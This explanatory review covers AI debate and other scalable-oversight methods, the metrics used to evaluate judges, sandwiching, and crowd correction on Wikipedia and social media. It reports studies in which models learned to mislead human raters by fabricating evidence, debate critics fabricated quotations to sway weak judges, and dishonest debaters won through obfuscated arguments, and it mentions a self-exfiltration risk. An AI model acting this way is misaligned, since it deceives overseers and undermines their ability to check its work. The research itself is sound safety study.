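# Adversarial correction and non-expert judges: evidence from public fact-checking and AI debate

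## Why let opponents correct each other before a judge who cannot check

In adversarial correction, someone with a reason to object attacks a claim where a judge or an audience can see it. Courts, wikis, question-and-answer sites and social media fact-checking programmes all work this way. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have also studied it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judge is the person, group or AI model that must decide whether the claim is true after seeing the exchange. A non-expert judge is one who cannot reliably settle the question without help.

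A patient hears one specialist recommend an operation and another advise against it. Both sound sure, and the patient lacks the medical training to test either opinion. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can ever have good reason to prefer one rival expert over another while remaining a novice. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, claims within the field whose truth the novice cannot check. The novice also struggles to tell whether the evidence, even if true, supports the conclusion. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, distinguishes assessing the issue oneself from assessing how reliable the experts are, and calls the first "extremely unpromising".

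Goldman nevertheless thinks that an argument between experts can help a novice who cannot follow all of it. If one expert answers every point the other raises, and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first has what Goldman calls dialectical superiority. This gives the novice some reason to think that the first expert knows more. But the inference is about the speakers rather than the subject, and it can be wrong because a quick, smooth answer may come from either command of the evidence or good coaching.

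### The parts of the process

A public fact-check, a trial and an AI debate all involve a claim, an objection, a reply, a judge and some reward for winning.

| Part | Public fact-check | Trial | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A post states something as fact | One party makes an allegation | An AI system gives an answer |
| Objection | A reader posts a correction | The other party cross-examines or calls its own expert | A second system attacks the answer or offers a rival one |
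| Reply | The author defends, amends or deletes the post | The first party answers | The first system answers the attack |
| Judge | Readers, or raters on the platform | A judge or jury | A person or a weaker AI model |
| Reward for winning | Reputation, attention, the satisfaction of being right | A favourable verdict | A training signal that makes the winning behaviour more likely |

The reply matters because an objection is also a claim and can be as wrong as the original one. Many public corrections get no reply because the author has left or does not care. Without the objection, debate becomes consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer to the judge. Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent adds.

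### Scalable oversight and the reward for persuasion

The AI case comes from a problem in training, where supervisors cannot fully check some of the work that AI systems do. Methods of supervising such work are called scalable oversight. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run.

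Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. This procedure doesn't measure truth directly. Raters' approval is a decent proxy for truth when they can tell right from wrong, but otherwise training rewards whatever makes an answer look right.

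Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with ordinary training methods. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to assess outputs from before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Their approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward used in training, and by 14.3 points on programming, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often. On items that the model got wrong both before and after training, their acceptance rate rose by about 24 points for reading and 18 for programming.

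Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. After training, they cherry-picked or fabricated supporting evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to run. The programming result needs some care because Wen and colleagues had no large set of human ratings for programs. They instead rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, to imitate how their evaluators checked code. An AI judge carries a similar risk. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that a system trained to satisfy a judge with no reference answer can become more convincing when wrong without becoming more accurate.

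Debate is one proposed remedy, meant to give a second system a reason to expose what the judge would miss. It is still a research method, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

### The 2018 debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins by ordering tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They can't demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but they can recognise when these are done well. On harder tasks they can't even do that, because the result may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might have flaws of its own, and so might any criticism of that criticism. In a debate, the systems continue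 this exchange until the judge knows enough to decide.

The basic game has these rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge's instruction might be to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which copies of one system improve by competing against each other. After training, a user can take the answer without running a debate.

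Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, one debater, says Alaska. Bob, the other, says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with each statement, so a judge who decided as soon as they felt confident could easily choose the wrong answer. The debate therefore ends when one debater no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind.

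The debate leaves out most of what bears on the choice, such as beaches and February temperatures. The full case for an answer is a large tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path through it. That path is informative only because each debater picks the strongest move available. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go who cannot evaluate any single move can still count the score at the end and see which of two strong players won.

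The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, Irving and colleagues hope that training will eventually lead both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because any lie would let the opponent win. They offered early support from a mathematical result about ideal players and a small experiment with images of digits, but said that whether the premise holds in a given setting is an empirical question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) soon raised the questions of whether the premise holds beyond easily checked facts and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

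OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, likens the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. But lawyers must argue the side that hired them, whereas these debaters choose their own positions and may even agree, so the rules force nobody to lie. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments, however many others the opponent has made. A human judge may find that rule unnatural, particularly when the unrefuted arguments are the moving ones. Experiments often assign sides instead of letting debaters choose. Irving and colleagues themselves assigned one player to lie in the image experiment, to test whether honesty would win.

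### What refuting a lie requires

Letting opponents correct each other helps a judge who cannot check their claims only if someone can find the flaw, that party has a reason to point it out, and the judge recognises the flaw when shown it. Each of these conditions can fail separately.

Irving and colleagues want debaters of roughly equal strength because a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways the weaker one cannot refute. Equal strength does not guarantee success, because some flaws are much easier to plant than to find. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-expert evaluators might get correct answers from experts. In OpenAI's early human studies, according to AISI, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments whose flaw neither the opponent nor the judge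 can feasibly locate.

Public correction depends on somebody bothering to object. Cunningham's Law, the internet adage that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one, assumes that somebody will. Debate gives each side a reason to object, because exposing the opponent's error wins the game. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but rejected the idea because, without a prior definition of honesty, the pair could collude on lies that fit together. They also worried that two debaters that had learned to be honest could lose the skill of catching lies through disuse, and that one of them could then return to lying and win for a while.

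Irving and colleagues discuss the recognition assumption with the most unease. They imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow to a single inference about "functors" and "adjoints". A judge who has never met these words might still see that the conclusion follows from the statements both sides accept. But people may not be able to do this reliably, and a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. People are also prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion.

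An experiment with AI judges points to the same weaknesses. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger AI debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. A proposer gave an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge summarised the critic's objection as testimony instead of checking it. Because both faults appeared together, the five pairings cannot show which one kept the verdicts from improving.

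### How the exchange can make a judge worse

An opponent can also lead the judge away from a correct answer. The objection may be false, the more confident side may win regardless of the facts, or the audience may share the error that someone is trying to correct. If false objections are easy to make and hard to rebut, the opponent has an incentive to mislead the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a critic earned reward by convincing a weaker AI judge that a solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic learned to fabricate quotations from the solution and falsely accuse its author of misreading the question, and the judge was easy to sway. Even so, this judge held up better during training with the dishonest critic than with no critic, so dishonest criticism does not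 necessarily make the process worthless.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI system's answers to difficult questions and let them research the answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers even when they were wrong. This suggests that a judge who has seen an answer may look for and find evidence that supports it. The study did not involve a debate, and a good opponent might have helped.

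Adding more people does less to fix errors they share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that repeated sampling can reduce noise in human judgments but not systematic error. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a related pattern when copies of one model judged a debate and then discussed it. In panels of three, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the 2018 premise. The challenge is indirect, because the researchers had planted the beliefs that the judges discussed, and no debater stood to gain by exposing a mistake. The pattern also reversed when the panels mixed different models.

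### Where crowds and AI debaters differ

Public fact-checking offers far more experience of adversarial correction than AI debate does, but several differences limit what carries over.

The first advantage of public fact-checking over AI debate is the number and variety of people involved. A false claim online may reach thousands of people with unrelated jobs and reading habits, and any one of them who knows the answer can correct it, whereas a standard AI debate has only two participants. But crowds can be less varied than they look. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

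AI debaters are often literally clones. Carro and colleagues used one model for both debaters, and Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both roles. This keeps the sides evenly matched, as the 2018 proposal intended, but if a model misses an error in its own work, its copy may miss it too. Using copies also removes clues that Goldman's novice could use, because both debaters have the same credentials and track record. Using different models may help less than one would hope. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

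Volunteers and AI debaters also have different incentives. Volunteers correct strangers for reputation, out of political loyalty or for fun, and they can stop whenever they like. AI debaters are trained to win. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for defeating the solution overrode that instruction, and the critics rarely conceded by late in training. Such a critic reliably objects, so its objections are weaker evidence of an error.

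People online vary widely in how persuasive they are, and few of them practise against one fixed audience. An AI debater in training does, and it may learn judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of being right. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on experiments in this field, Julian Michael answers that the opposing debater has to point out the manipulation. This works only if the judge can recognise the manipulation once an opponent has pointed it out.

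The last large difference is time, since a public dispute can stay open for years while new evidence arrives and readers look up sources. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, to hold the attention of human judges. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50 to 150 words because, without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. That limit also leaves an honest critic little room to explain a subtle mistake.

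## Measuring whether correction helped the judge

An exchange of arguments can change a judge's mind in either direction, so an evaluation has to count both kinds of change. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong judges who end up right. The reversal rate, r, is the share of initially right judges who end up wrong. If a share p of the judges start out right, the exchange corrects (1 − p)c of the whole group and misleads pr of it:

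change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pr

Accuracy rises only if the first term is larger than the second, which happens when p is below c/(c + r).

Suppose an exchange corrects 40% of wrong judges and misleads 20% of right ones. A group that starts at 60% accuracy gains 16 points and loses 12, for a net gain of 4. A group that starts at 80% gains 8 points and loses 16, for a net loss of 8. The break-even starting accuracy is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Above that, the exchange makes the group less accurate overall, even though it corrects wrong judges at twice the rate at which it misleads right ones.

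A high correction rate alone is weak evidence that the exchange helped judges. On a yes-or-no question, judges who ignored the exchange and tossed a coin would have correction and reversal rates of 50%. Judges who always copied a model that is right 75% of the time would correct 75% of their errors and lose 25% of their right answers, provided the model's mistakes were unrelated to theirs. Copying would raise the accuracy of judges who started below 75% and lower the accuracy of those who started above it.

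The net change in accuracy is not enough either. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. That rise could come from a process that corrected 28% of the judges who were wrong and misled nobody, or from one that corrected 56% and misled 40% of those who had been right. The second process would lower the accuracy of a group that started above about 58%, while the first would not lower it for any group.

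Both rates also depend on the judges and the questions. Two of Carro and colleagues' AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, started at about 85% accuracy when the researchers had planted no beliefs in them. After debate, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79.0%, though the fall was small enough that it may be due to chance. Anyone auditing a correction process should therefore measure c and r on judges and questions similar to those the process will involve.

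### What to compare the result with

The simplest baseline is the judge answering alone. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used it in a large comparison of AI judges. On some tasks, the debaters could quote from a source text that the judge could not read. Judges generally did better on these tasks with debate than alone, but they did better still when they could read the text themselves. A gain over the unaided judge may therefore come mostly from the information in the debaters' quotations rather than from the argument between them.

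A separate group of unaided judges also gives only an average, which can't show who changed their mind. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the exchange. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with the right general belief about the topic, to measure changes in both directions. But asking judges for an answer first may affect the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which people did worse with an AI system's help if they saw its answer before trying the problem themselves. People who use AI systems often see the answer first.

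The result of a comparison with consultancy depends on how the consultant gets the answer it argues for. In the usual version, researchers assign it the right answer in half the runs and the wrong one in the other half. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues describe this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The even split also lets researchers study as many wrong answers as right ones.

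Assigning the consultant the right answer half the time makes debate look better by comparison than it would in practice. If a judge accepts 90% of the right answers a consultant argues for and 70% of the wrong ones, this even split makes the judge correct 60% of the time. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is right 80% of the time, the same judge is correct 78% of the time. A debate that produced 70% accuracy would look 10 points better than consultancy in the first case and 8 points worse in the second.

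The second comparison is closer to how people use AI systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy setting, and that debate's advantage over consultancy was found in experiments where the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In ordinary use, the model chooses which answer to argue for.

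*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed making this the standard baseline. In Roger's version, the model picks a side and writes a justification, the non-expert estimates the probability that the side is correct, and that probability becomes the model's reward in training. After training, the user accepts whichever side the model picks. If the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for the falsehood, the model gets the most reward by choosing the truth, even if it would otherwise deceive the user. If the two cases are equally convincing, a deceptive model can choose the wrong answer every time, whereas assigning the side would give the user even odds of a correct answer.

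One researcher who replied to Roger doubted the main assumption. A judge may find a true argument more convincing than a false one when comparing the two, but may not when hearing only one of them. For example, a model could write equally plausible proofs that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational.

Another researcher, who had worked on debate experiments with the even split, defended it as a research tool. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything, which makes it hard to see whether one method of supervision gives the judge more information than another. Starting from even odds makes such a difference easier to detect. The same researcher added that the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the model also chooses its answer. The even split is therefore useful for testing whether an opponent adds information,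 but someone deciding whether to replace an ordinary AI assistant with a debate needs the comparison with open consultancy.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested open consultancy without the training step. On tasks with no hidden evidence, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time, and judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In the matching form of debate, judges were much better at spotting the model's wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Overall accuracy was no better than in open consultancy, and was lower for the weaker judges, so measuring only overall accuracy would have missed the improvement on wrong answers.

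### Counting false endorsements

A false endorsement is a verdict that accepts a wrong answer. Suppose two judges each assess 100 answers, 80 of which are right. One judge accepts every answer, and the other checks them.

| | Accepts everything | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 64 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false endorsements) | 20 | 4 |
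| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 | 0.51 |

The two judges have the same accuracy, but the first makes five times as many false endorsements. Elasky and colleagues argue that these errors do more harm when verdicts serve as training rewards. A false endorsement teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas wrongly rejecting an answer only withholds a deserved reward.

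The judges were scored with macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right answers and one for wrong answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were correct, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected. The judge who checks has a precision of 16/32 and a recall of 16/20, which gives an F1 of 0.62 for wrong answers, and has an F1 of 0.86 for right answers. The judge who accepts everything scores zero on wrong answers, which lowers the average.

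The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts at once:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of right answers rejected. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the verdicts are unrelated to which answers are right. If a judge accepts every answer, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is usually counted as 0.

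Unlike MCC, macro-F1 can rise when a critic merely makes judges less agreeable, without making them better informed. When half the answers are right, a judge who accepts everything gets a macro-F1 of 0.33, while one who tosses a coin gets 0.50, although neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that debate, where it helped, did more than make judges less agreeable. It cut the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed roughly flat. Judges who had only become more inclined to object would have rejected more right answers too.

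In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and treated a drop as the sign of reward hacking, in which the model exploits the judge's errors. Accuracy would be a poor way to detect this, because a model gives more right answers as it improves during training, so even a judge who approves everything becomes more accurate.

Judges' confidence needs to be measured separately from their accuracy. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are right. Bowman and colleagues grouped answers into five levels of confidence, took the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. If people are 42% confident in a group of answers and get 39% of them right, that group's gap is 3 points. Calibration matters because people who are confidently wrong have no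 reason to look for more evidence or ask an expert, as they could if they were unsure.

### Sandwiching

All these measures need known right answers, which supervisors of very capable AI systems will often lack. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using tasks that experts can do. The model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts, hence the name. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written.

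Bowman and colleagues give the example of people with no medical training who try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. In an inner loop, these non-experts adjust the model or their way of questioning it until they believe it is reliable. Experts then check the result. In an outer loop, researchers revise the method and run the test again. The researchers want a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt and know they have succeeded, so that people could later use it where no expert can check.

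Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from the MMLU test. The other, QuALITY, asked about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants could not read in full within the five-minute limit.

| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
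|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Model alone, direct question | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

People who used the model did better than either people or the model alone, and closed more than half of the gap between unaided people and experts. Their calibration improved on the stories but worsened on the exam questions. When the researchers combined participants' answers by a confidence-weighted vote, the exam answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time.

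The experiment was small, with results from four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task because that person, working alone, did better than the model and so didn't count as a non-expert. They also showed participants the right answer after every question. This let participants learn which ways of questioning the model worked, which would be impossible if nobody knew the answers.

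### Deference that looks like supervision

A person working with a model can outperform either one alone even if the person never evaluates what the model says. Recchia and colleagues measured the length of the conversations in Bowman and colleagues' transcripts. On the exam questions, conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when the final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and people did best when they did not consult the model at all. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

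A rough calculation with Bowman and colleagues' figures shows how much people could gain just by copying the model when they don't know the answer. Suppose people know 43% of the exam answers and guess among four options on the rest. They would score 57% alone, as the participants did. If they kept the answers they knew and copied the model on everything else, and the model was right 57% of the time there too, they would score about 76%. The real participants scored 75.4%. The calculation may overstate the gain from copying, because it assumes that people can tell exactly which answers they know and that the questions they find hard are no harder for the model.

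The transcripts do not prove that people behaved this way. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and more errors, even when people question the model carefully. The reading task also showed no link between conversation length and accuracy, and people who had not read the story had few answers of their own to rely on. But the strategy is enough to explain much of the exam result, and it stops working once the model knows everything its supervisor knows.

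Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, that participants were unlikely to answer correctly alone. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, talked to GPT-3.5, and answered again. The model's direct answers were right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read a short argument for each option before the conversation.

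Participants who had not read the arguments scored 69%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. Those who had read them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. In the extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that participants had begun at 55%. Talking to the model therefore seems to have clearly improved on participants' prior beliefs, but they did no better than if they had copied its answers. The arguments seemed to help on the questions that the model got wrong, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

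The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and better resources. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They also saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about what better guidance could do.

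Ten further people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so the result doesn't show that the AI answers were useless, but it is a reason to include unaided judges with the same time and tools.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. Elasky and colleagues' debates beat it in some pairings, but their judges were AI models. Carro and colleagues tested people, but assigned the consultant its side instead of letting it choose. Recchia and colleagues point out that judges may guess what a capable model would say before any debate starts. To test for this, they suggest showing judges the model's ordinary answer first, then checking whether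 the oversight method can overcome the resulting bias towards it.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

A judge may be accurate only because the model is honest. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models usually answer truthfully, OpenTrust would score well on judge accuracy, even though it involves no supervision and would give a model the same reward if it started lying.

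They propose measuring that reward directly, with the agent score difference (ASD). Researchers run the protocol twice on each question, instructing the model to argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. They then compare how far the judge believes it each time:

ASD = log(judge's probability for the true answer when the model argues for it) − log(judge's probability for the false answer when the model argues for that)

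If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in the first run and the false answer 0.6 in the second, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate runs. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes the model completely both times. A positive score means the model gains more from honesty than from lying, which Roger's open consultancy relies on.

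Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as debaters and consultants. They used a version of the score based on squared errors, equal to twice the gap between the two probabilities, which ranges from −2 to 2. Debate scored about 1.4 and consultancy about 0.3. The judge's own opinion, formed without hearing any argument, scored 1.24. Debate therefore rewarded honesty only slightly more than the unaided judge did, and most of its lead over consultancy came from consultancy's low score. A single argument with no questions from the judge scored 1.23, so the conversation with the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

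The measure depends on how well a model lies when told to. If current models argue for falsehoods less persuasively than they could, every protocol will seem to reward honesty more than it would if they lied as well as they could. An average can also hide rare failures, which matters for tasks where a single failure could cause serious harm. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a judge missing one piece of vulnerable code that lets an AI system copy itself out of its developer's control. They recommend that future tests also report each protocol's worst scores.

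## Getting errors challenged: wikis, question sites and replies on social media

No one is assigned to challenge errors on wikis, question sites and social media. People do it when they happen to notice one and care enough to reply.

### Cunningham's Law

Cunningham's Law is the adage about posting a wrong answer to get the right one. According to Today I Found Out's *Who was Cunningham of Cunningham's Law?*, the name first appeared online in 2010, in a comment to the New York Times by Steven McGeady, a former Intel executive. McGeady attributed the idea to Ward Cunningham, the inventor of the wiki and his colleague in the early 1980s. Cunningham denies having said it, and calls it "a misquote that disproves itself by propagating through the internet". Boing Boing (2022) likens it to a French saying about preaching the false to learn the true.

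The journalist Kevin Donnellan tested the law informally for an article in The Outline, *I spent a week being wrong online*. Donnellan's posts named the wrong states for national parks, described Archduke Franz Ferdinand as stabbed instead of shot, and placed a volcano on Mercury instead of Venus. Reddit and Facebook users corrected many of the mistakes, mostly kindly, though some missed a mistake because they were so eager to answer the question posted with it. Twitter users ignored nearly all the posts, perhaps because the new accounts had no followers. In a Facebook astronomy group with 240,000 members, the volcano post collected likes for hours before two people pointed out the error.

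The law claims that a wrong answer works better than a question. A fair test would require posting both on the same topics in the same forums, choosing at random which to post where. Donnellan posted no matching questions, and suspected that the forums that offered corrections would also have helped anyone who asked a question.

People sometimes correct errors without being asked, especially errors about their own lives. *SEAM* (2026) describes an AI system that recalled and connected a small community's earlier posts. The system's posts drew 155 replies from 21 people, and about a quarter of the replies corrected the system or added to the original post. One reply explained that an animal the system had recorded as a cat was a pet rat. These readers could object without doing any research because they already knew the right answer.

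### How Wikipedia turns disputes into text

Wikipedia lets anyone edit most of its articles and saves every version. An editor who objects to a sentence can change it, and another who disagrees can revert the change, which restores the earlier text. Administrators may block people who keep reverting each other, so both editors have a reason to argue about the wording on the article's talk page instead.

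Much of that argument concerns sources. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check information against reliable sources. An editor can therefore win by producing a source that supports the sentence, and someone who knows little about the subject can often judge whether it does. *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) gives the example of an article on a New York skyscraper that listed 24 elevators when its cited source listed 18. Bayer changed the number, and the article's main author added details on the talk page.

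The policy tests whether a source supports a statement, which is not quite the same as testing whether the statement is true. Another article said People magazine had placed the actor Chris Pratt second on its 2014 list of sexiest men. Bayer thought the magazine had probably never assigned a second place, but the news article cited for the claim plainly said it had. So the policy, which lets a non-expert settle a dispute, can also protect an error made by a normally reliable source.

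Many statements on Wikipedia have no source. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 English articles carried at least one "citation needed" tag in September 2025. Adding a tag is an easy way to object because the editor doesn't have to find the right answer, but it leaves that work to someone else.

A citation can discourage objections by making a statement look checked. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the nonprofit Wiki Education reports that an AI-text detector flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles written through its programmes. Staff read the flagged articles and found that more than two thirds contained plausible sentences citing real, relevant-looking sources that did not include the information.

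Wikipedia articles on contentious topics tend to become better when their editors are more ideologically polarised, according to *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, by Feng Shi and colleagues (2019). *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, cites this evidence. A likely reason is that each side questions claims the other would let pass, while the sourcing rules limit how either side can win a dispute. But the finding is a correlation, and an article's quality includes coverage and writing as well as accuracy.

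### How many errors remain

In 2005 the journal Nature asked experts to find errors in science articles from Wikipedia and the Encyclopaedia Britannica. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) reports averages of 3.85 errors per Wikipedia article and 2.92 per Britannica article. Wikipedia had roughly a third more errors, though people often cite the result as showing that the two were about equally accurate. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since volunteers have edited Wikipedia's articles for two more decades.

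In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for a narrower kind of failure, facts that contradict something elsewhere on Wikipedia. Their AI system, CLAIRE, checked 700 randomly chosen facts and flagged 44, of which people confirmed 23. About 3.3% of facts were therefore contradicted elsewhere, with a margin of 1.7 percentage points either way. The true rate may be higher because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. The method also can't detect an error that articles repeat consistently.

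*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compared statements in about 1,500 biographies with the sources they cite. About 27% of the cited statements examined in the body of the articles had no support in the sources that readers can open online. This figure is not an error rate, because some of the statements probably come from books or paywalled articles, and an AI model judged whether the sources supported them.

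The choice of model can matter a great deal in work like this. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared three automated checkers on 300 cited sentences from AI-written scientific summaries. The checkers largely agreed on which citations were sound, but when one flagged a citation as unsupported, another accepted it 60 to 80% of the time.

Bayer's experiment tested Wikipedia's best articles, the roughly 0.1% that have passed a review by other editors to become "featured articles". Every day for a month, Bayer asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to find at least one error in the featured article on the main page, then checked each objection. In 28 of 31 articles, at least one objection was valid. Some of the errors were trivial, but Bayer considered most of them worth correcting.

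Several of these errors had stayed visible for years. A vandal changed a building's floor count in 2020, and the wrong number stayed in the summary box even though the opening text gave the right one. A politician's article had the wrong date in its summary box for almost 13 years while giving the correct date elsewhere. Any attentive reader could have noticed these contradictions without expertise or another source, so having many readers evidently doesn't ensure that anyone will compare two parts of a page.

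Editors also introduce errors while trying to improve an article. A week before an article about a snooker tournament appeared on the main page, a copy editor changed the correct phrase "foul shots" to "four snookers", apparently after misreading "foul" as "four". The error remained until ChatGPT flagged it.

Retracted scientific papers offer a cleaner test of whether anyone objects, because the journal has already announced the problem. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) followed 1,181 citations of such papers. Editors had added about half before the retraction and another fifth afterwards without a warning in the text. These problematic citations went uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted only removals and warnings in the article's text as corrections, not notices in the reference list.

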